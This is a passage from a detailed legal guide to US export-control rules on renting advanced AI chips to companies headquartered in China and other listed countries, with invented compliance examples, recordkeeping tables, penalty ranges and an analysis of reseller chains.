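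It also does not appear to help suppliers, who have needed a licence for new deliveries to such data centres since 19 November. A separate 30-day savings clause for shipments that were already on their way expires on 19 December. Morrison Foerster describes it as conditional, so a supplier should check that a shipment qualifies before relying on the clause.

### What "future export restrictions" could mean

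BIS says that a data centre that misses the deadline and carries on may "face future export restrictions". This wording is strange, since one would expect BIS to say that an operator who ignored a licence requirement had broken the law.

The most likely explanation is that BIS isn't sure it has that authority. In 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that supplying computing power was not an export. If a service began in March 2026 and continues unchanged in March 2027, with the same customer using the same chips for the same work, nobody has shipped a chip or changed its use after the deadline. It is therefore hard to find an export, reexport or in-country transfer to license. BIS can still control the next delivery to the operator. It could refuse suppliers' licence applications, tell individual suppliers that they need a licence for anything they send the operator, or add the operator to the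 Entity List. The word "future" fits this explanation well.

A stricter reading relies on the word "must", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses when it tells these data centres to obtain a licence. BIS might also argue that some of the chips were never in the data centres lawfully. In its May guidance, it said the older licence requirement covers chips that are "for" companies headquartered in listed countries. If a Malaysian data centre bought 1,000 chips in 2025 under a contract to rent them all to a Beijing developer, BIS could say they were "for" the developer from the beginning.

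That argument is hard to reconcile with BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. The May guidance gave existing data centres only limited relief. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that they don't have to stop using their chips "because of this guidance", which leaves BIS free to rely on another rule.

The first reading is better for a service that doesn't change, but few services stay the same for long. Failed chips need replacing, which involves a new delivery. Customers also ask for more capacity and contracts come up for renewal, and BIS could treat either as a change of use. An operator that relies on the first reading may be within the law on 18 February but unable to repair its servers a few months later.

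The operator should also take legal advice before applying, because the application will describe its past service to BIS, which may consider that service unlawful. But if BIS returns the application because no licence is necessary, the operator will have that answer in writing. The Remote Access Security Act would largely remove this problem, because BIS would no longer have to find an export, reexport or transfer.

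### The January 2026 conditions as a model

BIS promises case-by-case review in its summary of section 744.24 but lists no standard conditions for approval. The nearest model is its January 2026 policy on chips for China and Macau. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200 doesn't.

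An exporter must make nine certifications to get case-by-case review. Several are about supply. For example, exports to China must not delay American orders, and the aggregate TPP of a given chip shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of that shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. These conditions make little sense for chips that have been in an Osaka data centre since 2025.

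The conditions on remote use would transfer more easily. They depend heavily on the "ultimate consignee", the company that finally receives the chips. The exporter has to obtain a description of the consignee's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS. The consignee then screens its own cloud customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), this screening mainly targets parties on US prohibited lists and those with ties to foreign militaries. An exporter in California thus vouches for checks that a data centre in Shanghai will carry out on companies the exporter has never met. Under section 744.24 the operator may be the applicant, in which case it would be vouching for its own checks.

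| January 2026 condition | What an operator could offer in a rental application | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A list of remote users with links to eight named countries | The name of each listed-country customer and subsidiary | Country Group D:5 has many more countries |
| A description of customer screening | Its written procedure, with a completed example | Users behind a reseller |
| No remote access for military or weapons users | Screening, a ban in the contract and a right to suspend | The customer's own users |
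| No transfer of trained model weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | A signed undertaking from the customer | Publicly released models |
| A description of physical security | Site plans and entry records | Little, for an established data centre |

The condition on model weights could cause the most trouble. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers often publish their weights, which on an ordinary reading transfers them to many undisclosed users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which set terms for pre-approved data centres under the AI Diffusion Rule, expressly allowed intentional publication. The January conditions contain no such exemption. If a customer plans to publish its model, the operator should say so in the application and ask the Bureau to permit it.

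The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires verification that cloud providers and their users will not give barred parties remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. A developer with a public chatbot can't rule out that someone from a barred party, such as an army officer, will use it. An operator that rents out bare machines can't see where a model's weights go once the customer downloads them. The operator can promise to screen customers, enforce a cap and act on what it learns, but it shouldn't certify that barred parties will never have access to its customers' models, because it can't check.

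### Why renting can be easier than buying

A group headquartered in Shanghai that wants 1,000 advanced chips faces different review policies depending on how it gets them.

| Transaction | Review policy |
|---|---|
| A supplier exports H200s from the United States to the group in Shanghai | Case by case, with the nine certifications |
| A distributor in Taiwan sends H200s to the group in Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
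| A supplier exports B200s to the group in Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
| A supplier delivers H200s to the group's subsidiary in Johor | Presumption of denial |
| An independent operator in Osaka rents H200s or B200s to the group | Case by case |

A presumption of denial means BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. The group could therefore find it easier to rent B200s, which it has almost no chance of buying, than to put H200s in its own building in Johor. Smaller purchases need a licence too, because the requirement for deliveries has no TPP threshold. The requirement also covers less powerful data-centre chips, which the May guidance didn't mention, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

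There is a reasonable case for treating renting more leniently, because an independent operator can limit the service, watch for changes and switch it off, while a company that owns the chips can sell them or move them to another country. It is harder to see why H200 exports to Shanghai should be reviewed more favourably than exports to the same group in Johor. BIS may have wanted the January policy to cover only sales that it could tie to American supply and testing, but that doesn't explain why the policy leaves out exports from the United States to Johor.

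An operator owned by a listed-country group can't necessarily use the more lenient policy for renting. If an application meets the criteria of more than one licensing policy, the policy in the January text takes priority. An application to supply new chips to a Shanghai-owned data centre would therefore probably face the presumption of denial, even if it described the project as cloud computing.

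### Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The separate licence for these five countries depends on where the chips are going. It has no TPP threshold, so even a single covered chip requires one. It also applies to deliveries within each country, such as a sale from one Malaysian company to another. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If an operator is building a site in a country that could be added, such as the Philippines, its contracts should allow for a delay.

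The table shows how the exemption for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent applies to new chips going to a data centre in Johor.

| Operator | Customer | Five-country licence? | Section 744.24 licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| Subsidiary of a Texas company | Malaysian bank | No, with reports | No |
| Subsidiary of a Texas company | Hangzhou company, 1,000 H100s | No, with reports | Yes |
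| Malaysian company | Hangzhou company, 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company | Californian AI developer | Probably | No |

The last case is uncertain because Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". The Japanese company could argue that its Californian customer is the end user. But if renting out a chip doesn't transfer it to the customer, the operator looks more like the end user. The supplier should ask BIS before shipping without a licence.

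When a delivery needs approval on both grounds, the supplier should describe both in its application. If the supplier mentions only the destination, BIS won't have considered the Hangzhou customer, and the licence may not cover that customer's use.

Morrison Foerster reports that the remote-access rule also restores older licence requirements for advanced chips going to countries in Groups D:1 and D:4. Group D:4 includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which both have large AI data-centre projects. Operators there may still need destination licences, even though BIS left both countries out of the new list of five.

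### Whether validated end-user status is still an option

A validated end user (VEU) is a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance to receive certain items without a new licence for each delivery. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the scheme to data centres. Three months later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the scheme and created "national" and "universal" versions.

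The revised terms were still in the EAR in August 2026. They were probably removed in November with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, since Morrison Foerster doesn't list them among the parts that remain. The original 2024 version may have replaced them. An operator should read the amended part 748, or ask BIS, before it spends money on an application.

That spending could be high. Under the 2025 terms, a data centre had to meet security standards based on those for sensitive US government cloud systems. Its core server areas could not have windows, and it needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to account for its chips at each site twice a year and report almost any ownership stake held by companies from listed countries.

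Even this wouldn't have solved the problem for an operator with large Chinese customers. The 2025 terms made the VEU responsible for ensuring that nobody used its items to support "activities described in part 744", and that part now includes section 744.24. VEU status would suit a Malaysian operator that wanted regular chip deliveries to serve Malaysian and American customers.

### Choosing between the options

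| Option | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | A large, well-documented customer with an ordinary commercial use | No certainty about timing or conditions |
| Stay at or below the threshold | A customer that can manage with fewer chips | Lost revenue and slower work for the customer |
| Separate the capacity | An operator with several independent sites | The customer can't use all its chips as one cluster |
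| End the contract | A customer that won't explain its ownership or work | Compensation claims and idle chips |
| Seek VEU status, if it still exists | Frequent deliveries for other customers | High cost, and no help with section 744.24 |

Separating capacity needs particular care. An operator could divide a customer's 1,200 H100s equally between two unlinked sites, each with 9,499,200 TPP. If the customer then ran its jobs across both sites as before, BIS would have good reason to ask whether the sites were really separate. The EAR also forbid transactions intended to evade them. The division is much easier to defend if the sites do different work and no jobs or data pass between them. Moving chips to a site in another country would be a reexport and may need its own licence.

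An operator can combine the first two options by applying for the full amount and staying under the threshold until BIS answers. That way, it keeps part of the revenue and doesn't depend on any interpretation of "future export restrictions".

### A contract in Incheon

In this invented example, an operator in Incheon, South Korea, has rented 1,200 H100s to an e-commerce company in Hangzhou since April 2026. The customer is training a customer-service chatbot, so the exclusion for recommender systems doesn't apply. The contract runs until March 2028 at $2 per chip-hour, or $57,600 a day. The chips are all in one data centre and have an aggregate TPP of 18,998,400. The operator has no other listed-country customers.

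The operator has also ordered 400 B200s for a Korean hospital group, for delivery on 1 June 2027. It expects to rent them out at $4 per chip-hour, or $38,400 a day for all 400.

Continuing without a licence after 17 February may be legal, but it would put the hospital's chips at risk. Ending the contract would cost the operator $57,600 a day until it found new customers. Cutting the Hangzhou company to 750 chips would cost $21,600 a day, and less once the operator had rented the other 450 to someone else. The company has answered every question about its ownership and work, so the operator sees no reason to end the contract. It decides to apply for a licence and reduce the service if none arrives in time.

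| Date | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Freezes the customer at 1,200 chips and asks for a technical description of the chatbot |
| 21 December | Files its application, for which 90 days would end on 21 March |
| 11 January 2027 | Has its supplier file a separate application for the hospital's chips |
| 19 January | Submits a comment asking BIS to extend the window for pending applications |
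| 25 January | Gives the customer the 21 days' notice that the contract requires |
| 15 February | Has no licence yet, so it cuts the customer to 750 chips, or 11,874,000 TPP |
| 18 March | Receives a licence for 1,200 chips |
| 20 April | Learns that the supplier has its licence, and restores the full service |

The operator waits a month after getting its own licence because of the hospital's chips. A supplier has to consider what the data centre "will provide", so it appears to need a licence as soon as it knows that the operator plans to go back above the threshold. If the supplier's application had still been pending in mid-May, the operator would have had to choose between the hospital's chips and the 450 extra H100s for the Hangzhou company. The hospital's chips earn more, so it would have kept the Hangzhou company at 750 H100s and told the supplier so in writing. Restoring the full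 service the week after delivery would then have made that statement look false.

The licence names the Hangzhou company as the only listed-country customer and limits it to 1,200 H100s. The customer may not resell the capacity, and the operator must send BIS regular reports and tell it about any change in the customer's ownership. At the operator, an engineer sets the cap in the scheduling software, where the customer can't change it. The contracts team writes the resale ban and a duty to report any takeover into the customer's contract. A compliance officer compares the customer's user accounts with the licence every month.

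In July the customer asks for accounts for a new subsidiary in Jakarta, which would use 100 of the existing 1,200 chips. The aggregate TPP wouldn't change, and the subsidiary has the same parent, but the licence doesn't name the subsidiary, so the operator refuses to open the accounts until BIS agrees to add it.

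## Records, reports and the consequences of a breach

Part 762 of the EAR determines which records the operator in Incheon should still have in 2031. BIS could still ask it then to prove that its Hangzhou customer had access to no more than 750 chips while the licence application was pending. By that time, the engineer who set the cap may have left, and the scheduling software may have overwritten the setting.

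### Who keeps records, and for how long

The recordkeeping duty in Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers exports from the United States and any known reexport, transshipment or diversion of the exported items. It binds companies under US jurisdiction that take part in such transactions, and any company, American or foreign, that another provision of the EAR requires to keep records. A Japanese operator with no American staff or assets might argue that it fits neither description, but that argument becomes much weaker once it holds a BIS licence.

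The list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.2 Records to be retained* includes contracts, correspondence, memoranda, notes and financial records. A salesperson's chat with a customer about the customer's head office is correspondence, even in a messaging app that deletes everything after 90 days. Companies don't have to keep copies of documents they filed through SNAP-R.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* requires companies to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including the original export, any known later transfer or diversion, and any other end to the transaction. The Incheon contract ends in March 2028, so the safe course is to keep its records until at least March 2033, regardless of when the chips arrived. If BIS or another agency asks for a record in the meantime, the company may not destroy it without written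 permission. Since March 2025, the Treasury's sanctions office has required companies to keep records for ten years, and some operators may find it simpler to use that period for everything.

Officials can ask a company in the United States to produce its records for inspection and copying at no cost to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 762.7 Producing and inspecting records* encourages voluntary cooperation, but BIS can issue a subpoena if a company refuses. Companies abroad that must keep records must also produce them on request. An American court would have trouble enforcing this duty abroad, but if officials can't confirm that a company is a legitimate recipient, BIS can put it on its Unverified List, which restricts deliveries to it.

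### What those records look like in a data centre

Part 762 doesn't mention scheduling software or reserved capacity. A cloud operator could adapt it as follows.

| Record | What to keep | What often goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership evidence | Register extracts, ownership charts and proof of each headquarters, with the date of each check | The version that was current when the operator approved the customer |
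| Contracts | The signed contract, every amendment and any side letter | Capacity increases that the parties agreed by email |
| Capacity | The chips each customer could use on each date, and the data centre's total | Settings that the software overwrites |
| Warning signs | The concern, the questions, the evidence and the decision | Concerns that the operator resolved by telephone |
| Licence conditions | The licence, the person responsible for each condition and proof of each check | Checks that found no problem |

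The operator needs a record of the data centre's total capacity because BIS gives weight to a customer's share of it, as well as to the 12,000,000 threshold. It should also record who will receive the trained model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), reports that computing power can be "for" a listed-country company when a customer from elsewhere trains a model for that company or provides it with one, if there is knowledge of this.

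Local permits belong in the same file. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

Section 762.5 of the EAR requires a company that keeps reproductions of original records electronically to use a system that logs each change, who made it and when. A dashboard that displays only today's allocation can't be used to check last year's. The simplest remedy is to export the allocation table every night and whenever someone changes a cap, and to store the copies where the sales and engineering teams can't edit them.

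The invented record below concerns an operator in Fukuoka with 2,400 H100s.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 8 March 2027 | We approved 450 H100s for Customer B, which had asked for 500. |
| Status of Customer B | It is a Singapore company. A company headquartered in Chengdu owns 100% of it. It is a listed-country customer. Evidence: register extract of 1 March; parent's 2026 annual report. |
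| Other listed-country customers | Customer A can use 300 H100s. We have no others. Evidence: allocation table of 8 March; customer review of 26 February. |
| Count | 300 + 450 = 750 chips. 750 × 15,832 = 11,874,000 TPP. The 500 requested would have made the total 12,665,600. |
| Method | We added both customers and used the most chips that each can use. We excluded no recommender work. |
| Share of data centre | 750 of 2,400 chips, or 31% |
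| Linked sites | None. Evidence: network diagram of 12 February. |
| Warning sign | The sign-up form gave Singapore as the parent's head office. A local employee had entered the subsidiary's own address. The parent's annual report and its chief executive's employment contract both give Chengdu. |
| Use | Customer B will train a translation model for its own app. Evidence: technical plan; contract clause 6, which bans resale. |
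| Control | An engineer set a cap of 450 at 16:10. A test request for a 451st chip failed. |
| Approved by | Head of compliance, who earns no commission |
| Review again if | Either customer asks for more chips, either changes owner, or we connect this site to another. |

An inspector could repeat the calculation, look up each document and see why the customer didn't get the 500 chips it wanted, without help from anyone at the company. Even if the inspector disagreed with the method, the operator would be much better off than if it had to guess years later what its method was.

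### The monthly reports

The exemption for American companies from the separate five-country licence depends on reports to BIS under the new section 743.10 of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor files these reports. For a new shipment to a Texas company's data centre in Johor, the chip supplier would normally file. The data centre company would have to file if it transferred some of the chips to another American-owned company in Malaysia.

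The contents, as 日本時事新聞 describes them, include:

- the name, address and telephone number of every party to the transaction and of its ultimate parent
- the final destination
- the classification number, product name and TPP of the items

Stan describes the reports as monthly, but a supplier should take the filing date from section 743.10. It should also ask the data centre for its details before shipping, so that a missing telephone number doesn't delay the report. BIS could decide that a supplier who misses a report loses the exemption. The supplier would then have delivered chips without a licence, which is far more serious than filing late.

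BIS estimates that the rule will add a net total of about 970 submissions a year, taking 440 hours and costing $16,720 in total, or about 27 minutes and $17 each. The number of submissions seems low if many American-owned data centres in the five countries buy chips every month, and 27 minutes can hardly include the time it takes to trace a customer's owners.

The exclusion for recommender systems also depends on reporting, according to both EconoTimes and 日本時事新聞, so an operator can't leave ranking chips out of its count just by keeping a note of the reason. The report would most naturally come from the party that would otherwise need the licence, which is usually the operator for chips already in place. The rule defines recommender systems as those designed and used solely to rank, filter or recommend. AI that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify, even if it also recommends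 products. The operator's records should contain enough technical detail to show which kind of system the customer runs.

### Telling BIS about a mistake

A company that finds a possible violation can report it to BIS through a voluntary self-disclosure under section 764.5 of the EAR. For a significant violation, the company first sends BIS's Office of Export Enforcement a short notification and then has 180 days to investigate and send a full account, with supporting documents. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years. For minor or technical violations, a much shorter account is enough.

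The operator in Nagoya that stopped tracing its customer's ownership at Singapore could use this procedure. If it notified BIS on 10 June 2027, its full account would be due by 7 December. The account would explain who approved the customer, why the check stopped too early, how many chips the customer had on each date and what the operator had since changed.

A disclosure earns credit only if BIS receives it before the government has learned substantially the same information from someone else and begun an inquiry. In the Nagoya example, the supplier found the Shenzhen parent first and has its own reasons to tell BIS. The operator could lose the credit if it investigates internally for two months before sending the first notification.

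Disclosure is also risky because it gives BIS evidence it might never have found, and BIS can still impose a penalty or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. The Justice Department has its own disclosure policy, so a company that suspects deliberate wrongdoing should take advice on whether to disclose to both agencies. But under BIS's penalty guidelines, deliberately withholding a significant violation can increase the penalty. Prompt disclosure is usually the better choice for a serious breach that a supplier, an employee or a customer's prospectus could reveal.

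### The Cloud Security Act and customer privacy

A disclosure about the operator's own conduct may contain a customer's information, and an American cloud company can't always hand that over. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The lawmakers said existing law prevents companies from disclosing customer content or records to the government.

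The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' files to anyone, or records about customers to the government. Exceptions include the customer's consent and legal process. The government can use a subpoena to get basic details such as a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment, but it generally needs a warrant for the contents of files.

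An American provider that notices a suspicious training run may therefore have to wait for a subpoena before reporting it, and officials who don't know about the run have no reason to issue one. The bill would let the provider report the run without being asked. In the meantime, the provider can ask customers to accept a contract clause allowing it to give BIS their ownership details, capacity records and related correspondence. It needs such a clause for licence applications anyway.

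Accounts of the bill differ on whether it would also impose a duty. IANS describes voluntary reports, while Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) says the bill would require American cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks to find out whether certain foreign entities were using US data centres to train AI models. The bill could contain both. It had no number at the end of June, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

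The bill would give little help to a foreign operator, whose difficulties are more likely to come from local law. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits when a company may transfer personal data in response to a demand from a foreign court or authority. That can affect login records and directors' home addresses, but not the number of chips a company rents. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires organisations to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities. An operator should therefore collect evidence of who owns a customer before the service starts, with the customer's agreement, since a customer in China may be unable to send it after BIS has begun asking questions.

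### Fines, prison and losing access to chips

| | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS | A federal court, after a prosecution by the Justice Department |
| State of mind | Generally none | Wilful violation |
| Maximum fine per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million |
| Prison | No | Up to 20 years for an individual |

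BIS normally adjusts the $374,474 civil penalty figure for inflation each January. That amount dates from January 2025, and compute-law-blog.pages.dev, a blog about computing law, still gives it in a post that covers the January 2026 chip policy.

Civil liability under the EAR is generally strict, so BIS doesn't have to show that a company intended to break the law or knew it was doing so. But section 744.24 depends on knowledge, so an operator that honestly and reasonably believes a customer is Korean may not have committed a violation. If it knows the customer is Chinese but misunderstands how to add up TPP, it is probably liable. Wilfulness is harder to prove, because prosecutors generally have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

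Failing to keep required records and making false statements to BIS are violations in themselves, so an operator could pay a penalty for either even if every customer followed the rules.

A "transaction" is hard to value when nobody has sold anything. Under its guidelines, last overhauled in September 2024, BIS first looks at invoices and similar documents. If the value still isn't clear, it may consider the market value of the items or the company's economic benefit. In the Nagoya case, the 900 H100s would be worth $22.5 million at an assumed $25,000 each, while five months' rent at $2 per chip-hour would come to about $6.5 million. The table applies the guidelines' starting points to both values and treats the breach as a single violation.

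| Type of case | Starting point | Using the rent | Using the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $3.2 million | $11.3 million |
| Ordinary, not disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $6.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | Up to half the legal maximum | $6.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to the legal maximum | $13 million | $45 million |

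BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as cooperation, the quality of the company's compliance programme and the harm to national security. An operator would argue that the figure should be based on the rent, since that is all it received. BIS could reasonably argue for using the value of the chips, because the violation is an unlicensed transfer of them.

A foreign operator may worry more about losing supplies than about a fine. A denial order bars a company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and bars others from supplying those items to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without a hearing, and then renew it. For a data centre, that could prevent expansion and cut off replacement chips, repairs and software updates. Placement on the Entity List has a similar effect,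 although suppliers can still apply for licences. BIS specifically threatens listing and temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in evading the remote-access rule.

### How BIS has priced failures to check

No settlement under section 744.24 exists yet, but two cases about sales to companies on the Entity List give some idea of the range.

In November 2024 the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty for 74 shipments, worth $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. GlobalFoundries was sending the company wafers on behalf of a customer. It had not entered SJ Semiconductor in its system as a party to the transactions, so its screening software never checked the name. GlobalFoundries disclosed the violations itself and cooperated, and its penalty was about 3% of the value of the shipments.

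Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and equipment for designing chips, fared much worse in July 2025. It had sold about $45 million of products to Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Employees at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew about the connection, and one told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. The company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and agreed to pay more than $140 million in total. BIS's penalty was about $95 million, roughly twice the value of the sales.

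The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of disclosure on the penalty. A cloud operator can easily make the same mistake as GlobalFoundries if it screens the company that signs the contract but not the one that uses the chips. The Cadence case is a warning that messages between employees can be evidence of what a company knew. If an operator's Shanghai sales office knows who a customer's real parent is, the operator can't rely on less incriminating records at its head office.

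### Services that began before the rule

The hardest penalty question concerns the years when most of the industry believed that renting was lawful. In the remote-access rule, BIS makes statements about what its older controls already covered. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS says that since October 2023 these controls have been meant to stop companies from China and similar countries from putting cloud servers or data centres in other countries to continue training AI models. It adds that the controls apply in two situations:

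- a listed-country company buys the chips
- a listed-country company is the main remote user and uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power

BIS's interpretation of the licence requirement makes past contracts risky. Suppose an independent operator in Johor bought 1,000 H100s in 2024, having already agreed to rent 600 of them to a Beijing developer. In BIS's view, the supplier needed a licence to deliver the chips, even though the developer never owned any of them.

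The statement also matters for new services, because it has no TPP threshold. If a small data centre has 400 H100s and rents 250 to a Shanghai company, it supplies 3,958,000 TPP, about a third of the 12,000,000 that triggers section 744.24. But the customer has 62.5% of the site's capacity, and on BIS's view a supplier that knows this may need a licence under the older control, with a presumption of denial. To avoid a dispute, a small operator below the threshold should therefore also keep listed-country customers at or below half of the site's capacity, or ask BIS first.

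Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions are the most obvious ground for contesting them. The older licence requirement also does not mention remote users or a 50% share. BIS's 2023 description of the requirement's purpose doesn't settle the matter either, because a company that puts its own servers in Malaysia differs from one that rents someone else's.

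Recent language from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suggests that the law has changed. BIS calls the new control an "extension" of existing ones, and in its press release it describes the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with controls on shipments. Neither phrase fits well with the idea that large rentals already needed a licence.

BIS can reply that its opinions were about supplying computing power, not delivering the chips. This argument is respectable if a company built a data centre for one Chinese developer and the supplier knew it. It is much weaker if the operator found the developer a year after the chips arrived. The 50% test is an even weaker basis for punishing past conduct, because nobody could have derived that figure from the older text.

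American courts generally expect an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids before it imposes a penalty. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its own rules, partly because that reading would have imposed heavy liability for conduct that took place long before the department adopted it. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions. An operator may have no practical chance to test whether BIS gave fair notice until BIS tries to penalise it or refuses a licence for its next order.

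An operator with such a contract can describe the facts to BIS, in a licence application or a disclosure, without agreeing that they amount to a violation. The government generally has five years to bring a case, and the headquarters requirement took effect on 17 November 2023, so the earliest deliveries under it could remain open to challenge until November 2028. Purchase orders, records of when each customer signed and any legal advice based on the 2009 opinion are worth keeping at least that long. They may show that the operator signed its Chinese customer only after the chips arrived, or that it relied in good faith on BIS's published view.

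## How the duties fall on resellers, data-centre landlords and neoclouds

Different companies often hold the purchase orders for a data centre's chips and the contracts with its customers. A neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, may lease its chips from a finance company, put them in another company's building and sell much of the computing power through resellers. Section 744.24 places the duty to get a licence on whoever makes an export, reexport or transfer, and it isn't always obvious who that is in a chain like this.

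### Who controls what, and who can know what

| Link | What it controls | What it can usually know | Position under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Which buyers get chips | The buyer, and often the planned site | Applicant for deliveries it makes |
| Server maker | Delivery of finished servers | The delivery address and what the data centre tells it | Applicant for deliveries it makes |
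| Chip owner, such as a leasing company | Who leases the chips | The lease, the location and who pays | Possible applicant, on delivery or a change of use |
| Landlord | Space, electricity and entry to the building | Its tenants and how much power they draw | Usually neither, but a useful source |
| Neocloud | Who can use the chips, and how many | Contracts, caps, payments and logins | Natural applicant for a change of use |
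| Reseller | Who uses the capacity it has bought | Its own customers | Main source of information, and possibly an applicant |
| Final user | What the chips compute | Its owners and its purpose | Source of information |

It is uncertain whether a landlord must get a licence when the use of the chips later changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts that duty on the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer", and people in the industry often call the landlord the "data centre operator". Read literally, "operator" could include a company that only powers and cools the building. But "other" implies that owners and operators need a licence only when they make the transfer themselves, and a landlord with no say over who uses the chips doesn't seem to do that.

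The landlord still can't ignore a breach. General Prohibition Ten prohibits storing or servicing chips with knowledge of a violation, and section 764.2 of the EAR separately forbids causing, aiding or permitting one. If a tenant's engineer tells the building manager that the tenant is over the threshold without a licence, the landlord should take legal advice before providing another rack.

The duties of resellers are harder to determine. They don't own or move chips, but they can change what the chips are used for by signing a new customer. BIS could treat the reseller as the party making the transfer, or say that it caused the neocloud to make an unlicensed one. The neocloud shouldn't count on the reseller to apply for a licence, since the reseller may believe it doesn't need one. A reseller that lies about its customers also risks violating section 764.2, which forbids misleading BIS even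 through another person, such as the neocloud that files the application.

### Computing power that someone sells on

The control covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power "to or for" a listed-country customer. The two pairs of words make four combinations:

| | To the customer | For the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A Shanghai developer rents chips from a neocloud. | The neocloud trains a model on the developer's behalf. |
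| Indirect | The developer rents the same chips through a reseller. | A Munich engineering firm rents chips through a reseller to run crash simulations for a carmaker in Chongqing. |

The Munich firm is the easiest to overlook. Neither it nor the reseller has ownership ties to China, so an ownership check would clear both. No one in Chongqing ever has a password. The neocloud would learn about the carmaker only by asking what the work is for.

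A reseller's own headquarters can also matter. If a reseller headquartered in Hong Kong buys access to 800 H100s from a neocloud and sells all the capacity to Korean hospitals, the neocloud is still giving a listed-country customer access to 800 chips, and on the natural reading all of them count. If the reseller is headquartered in Amsterdam, only its listed-country customers count.

The term "indirect" needs a limit, but BIS's explanation of the control doesn't give one. A Toronto company might rent chips to run a translation app whose subscribers include a retailer in Shanghai. The retailer gets some benefit from the chips, just as anyone who uses a website benefits from the servers behind it. A sensible test would be whether the end customer can choose what the chips compute, for example by training its own model or running its own code. The Munich firm's client would meet that test because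 it commissioned computing, but the retailer would not because it only bought translations. BIS has not adopted this suggested test.

### A sale through a reseller in Madrid

In this invented example, a Dublin leasing company owns 2,400 H200s and leases them to a neocloud headquartered in Lisbon. The chips are in a landlord's building in Madrid. The neocloud rents 200 of them to a logistics company headquartered in Hong Kong and another 1,000 to a reseller in Amsterdam, which so far has only European customers.

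In March 2027 a company in Frankfurt asks the reseller for 800 chips to train robots to recognise household objects. The company is a subsidiary of an appliance maker headquartered in Qingdao, so it is a listed-country customer. With the logistics company's 200 chips, the total would be 1,000 H200s, or 15,832,000 TPP.

Nothing would look different to the neocloud, because the reseller would still have 1,000 chips and pay the same amount, and no equipment would move. The neocloud would learn that it needs a licence only if its contract required the reseller to tell it, which is why each company in the chain has its own question to ask.

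| Who asks | Whom | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Frankfurt company | Its ultimate parent, which group companies will use the chips, and whether the work is for anyone else |
| Neocloud | Reseller | Every listed-country customer, the most chips each can use, and whether any of them may resell |
| Leasing company | Neocloud | The aggregate TPP going to listed-country customers, and any licence that covers it |
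| Landlord | Each tenant | The tenant's total for the building |
| Supplier of new servers | Neocloud | The same total, including contracts that haven't started |

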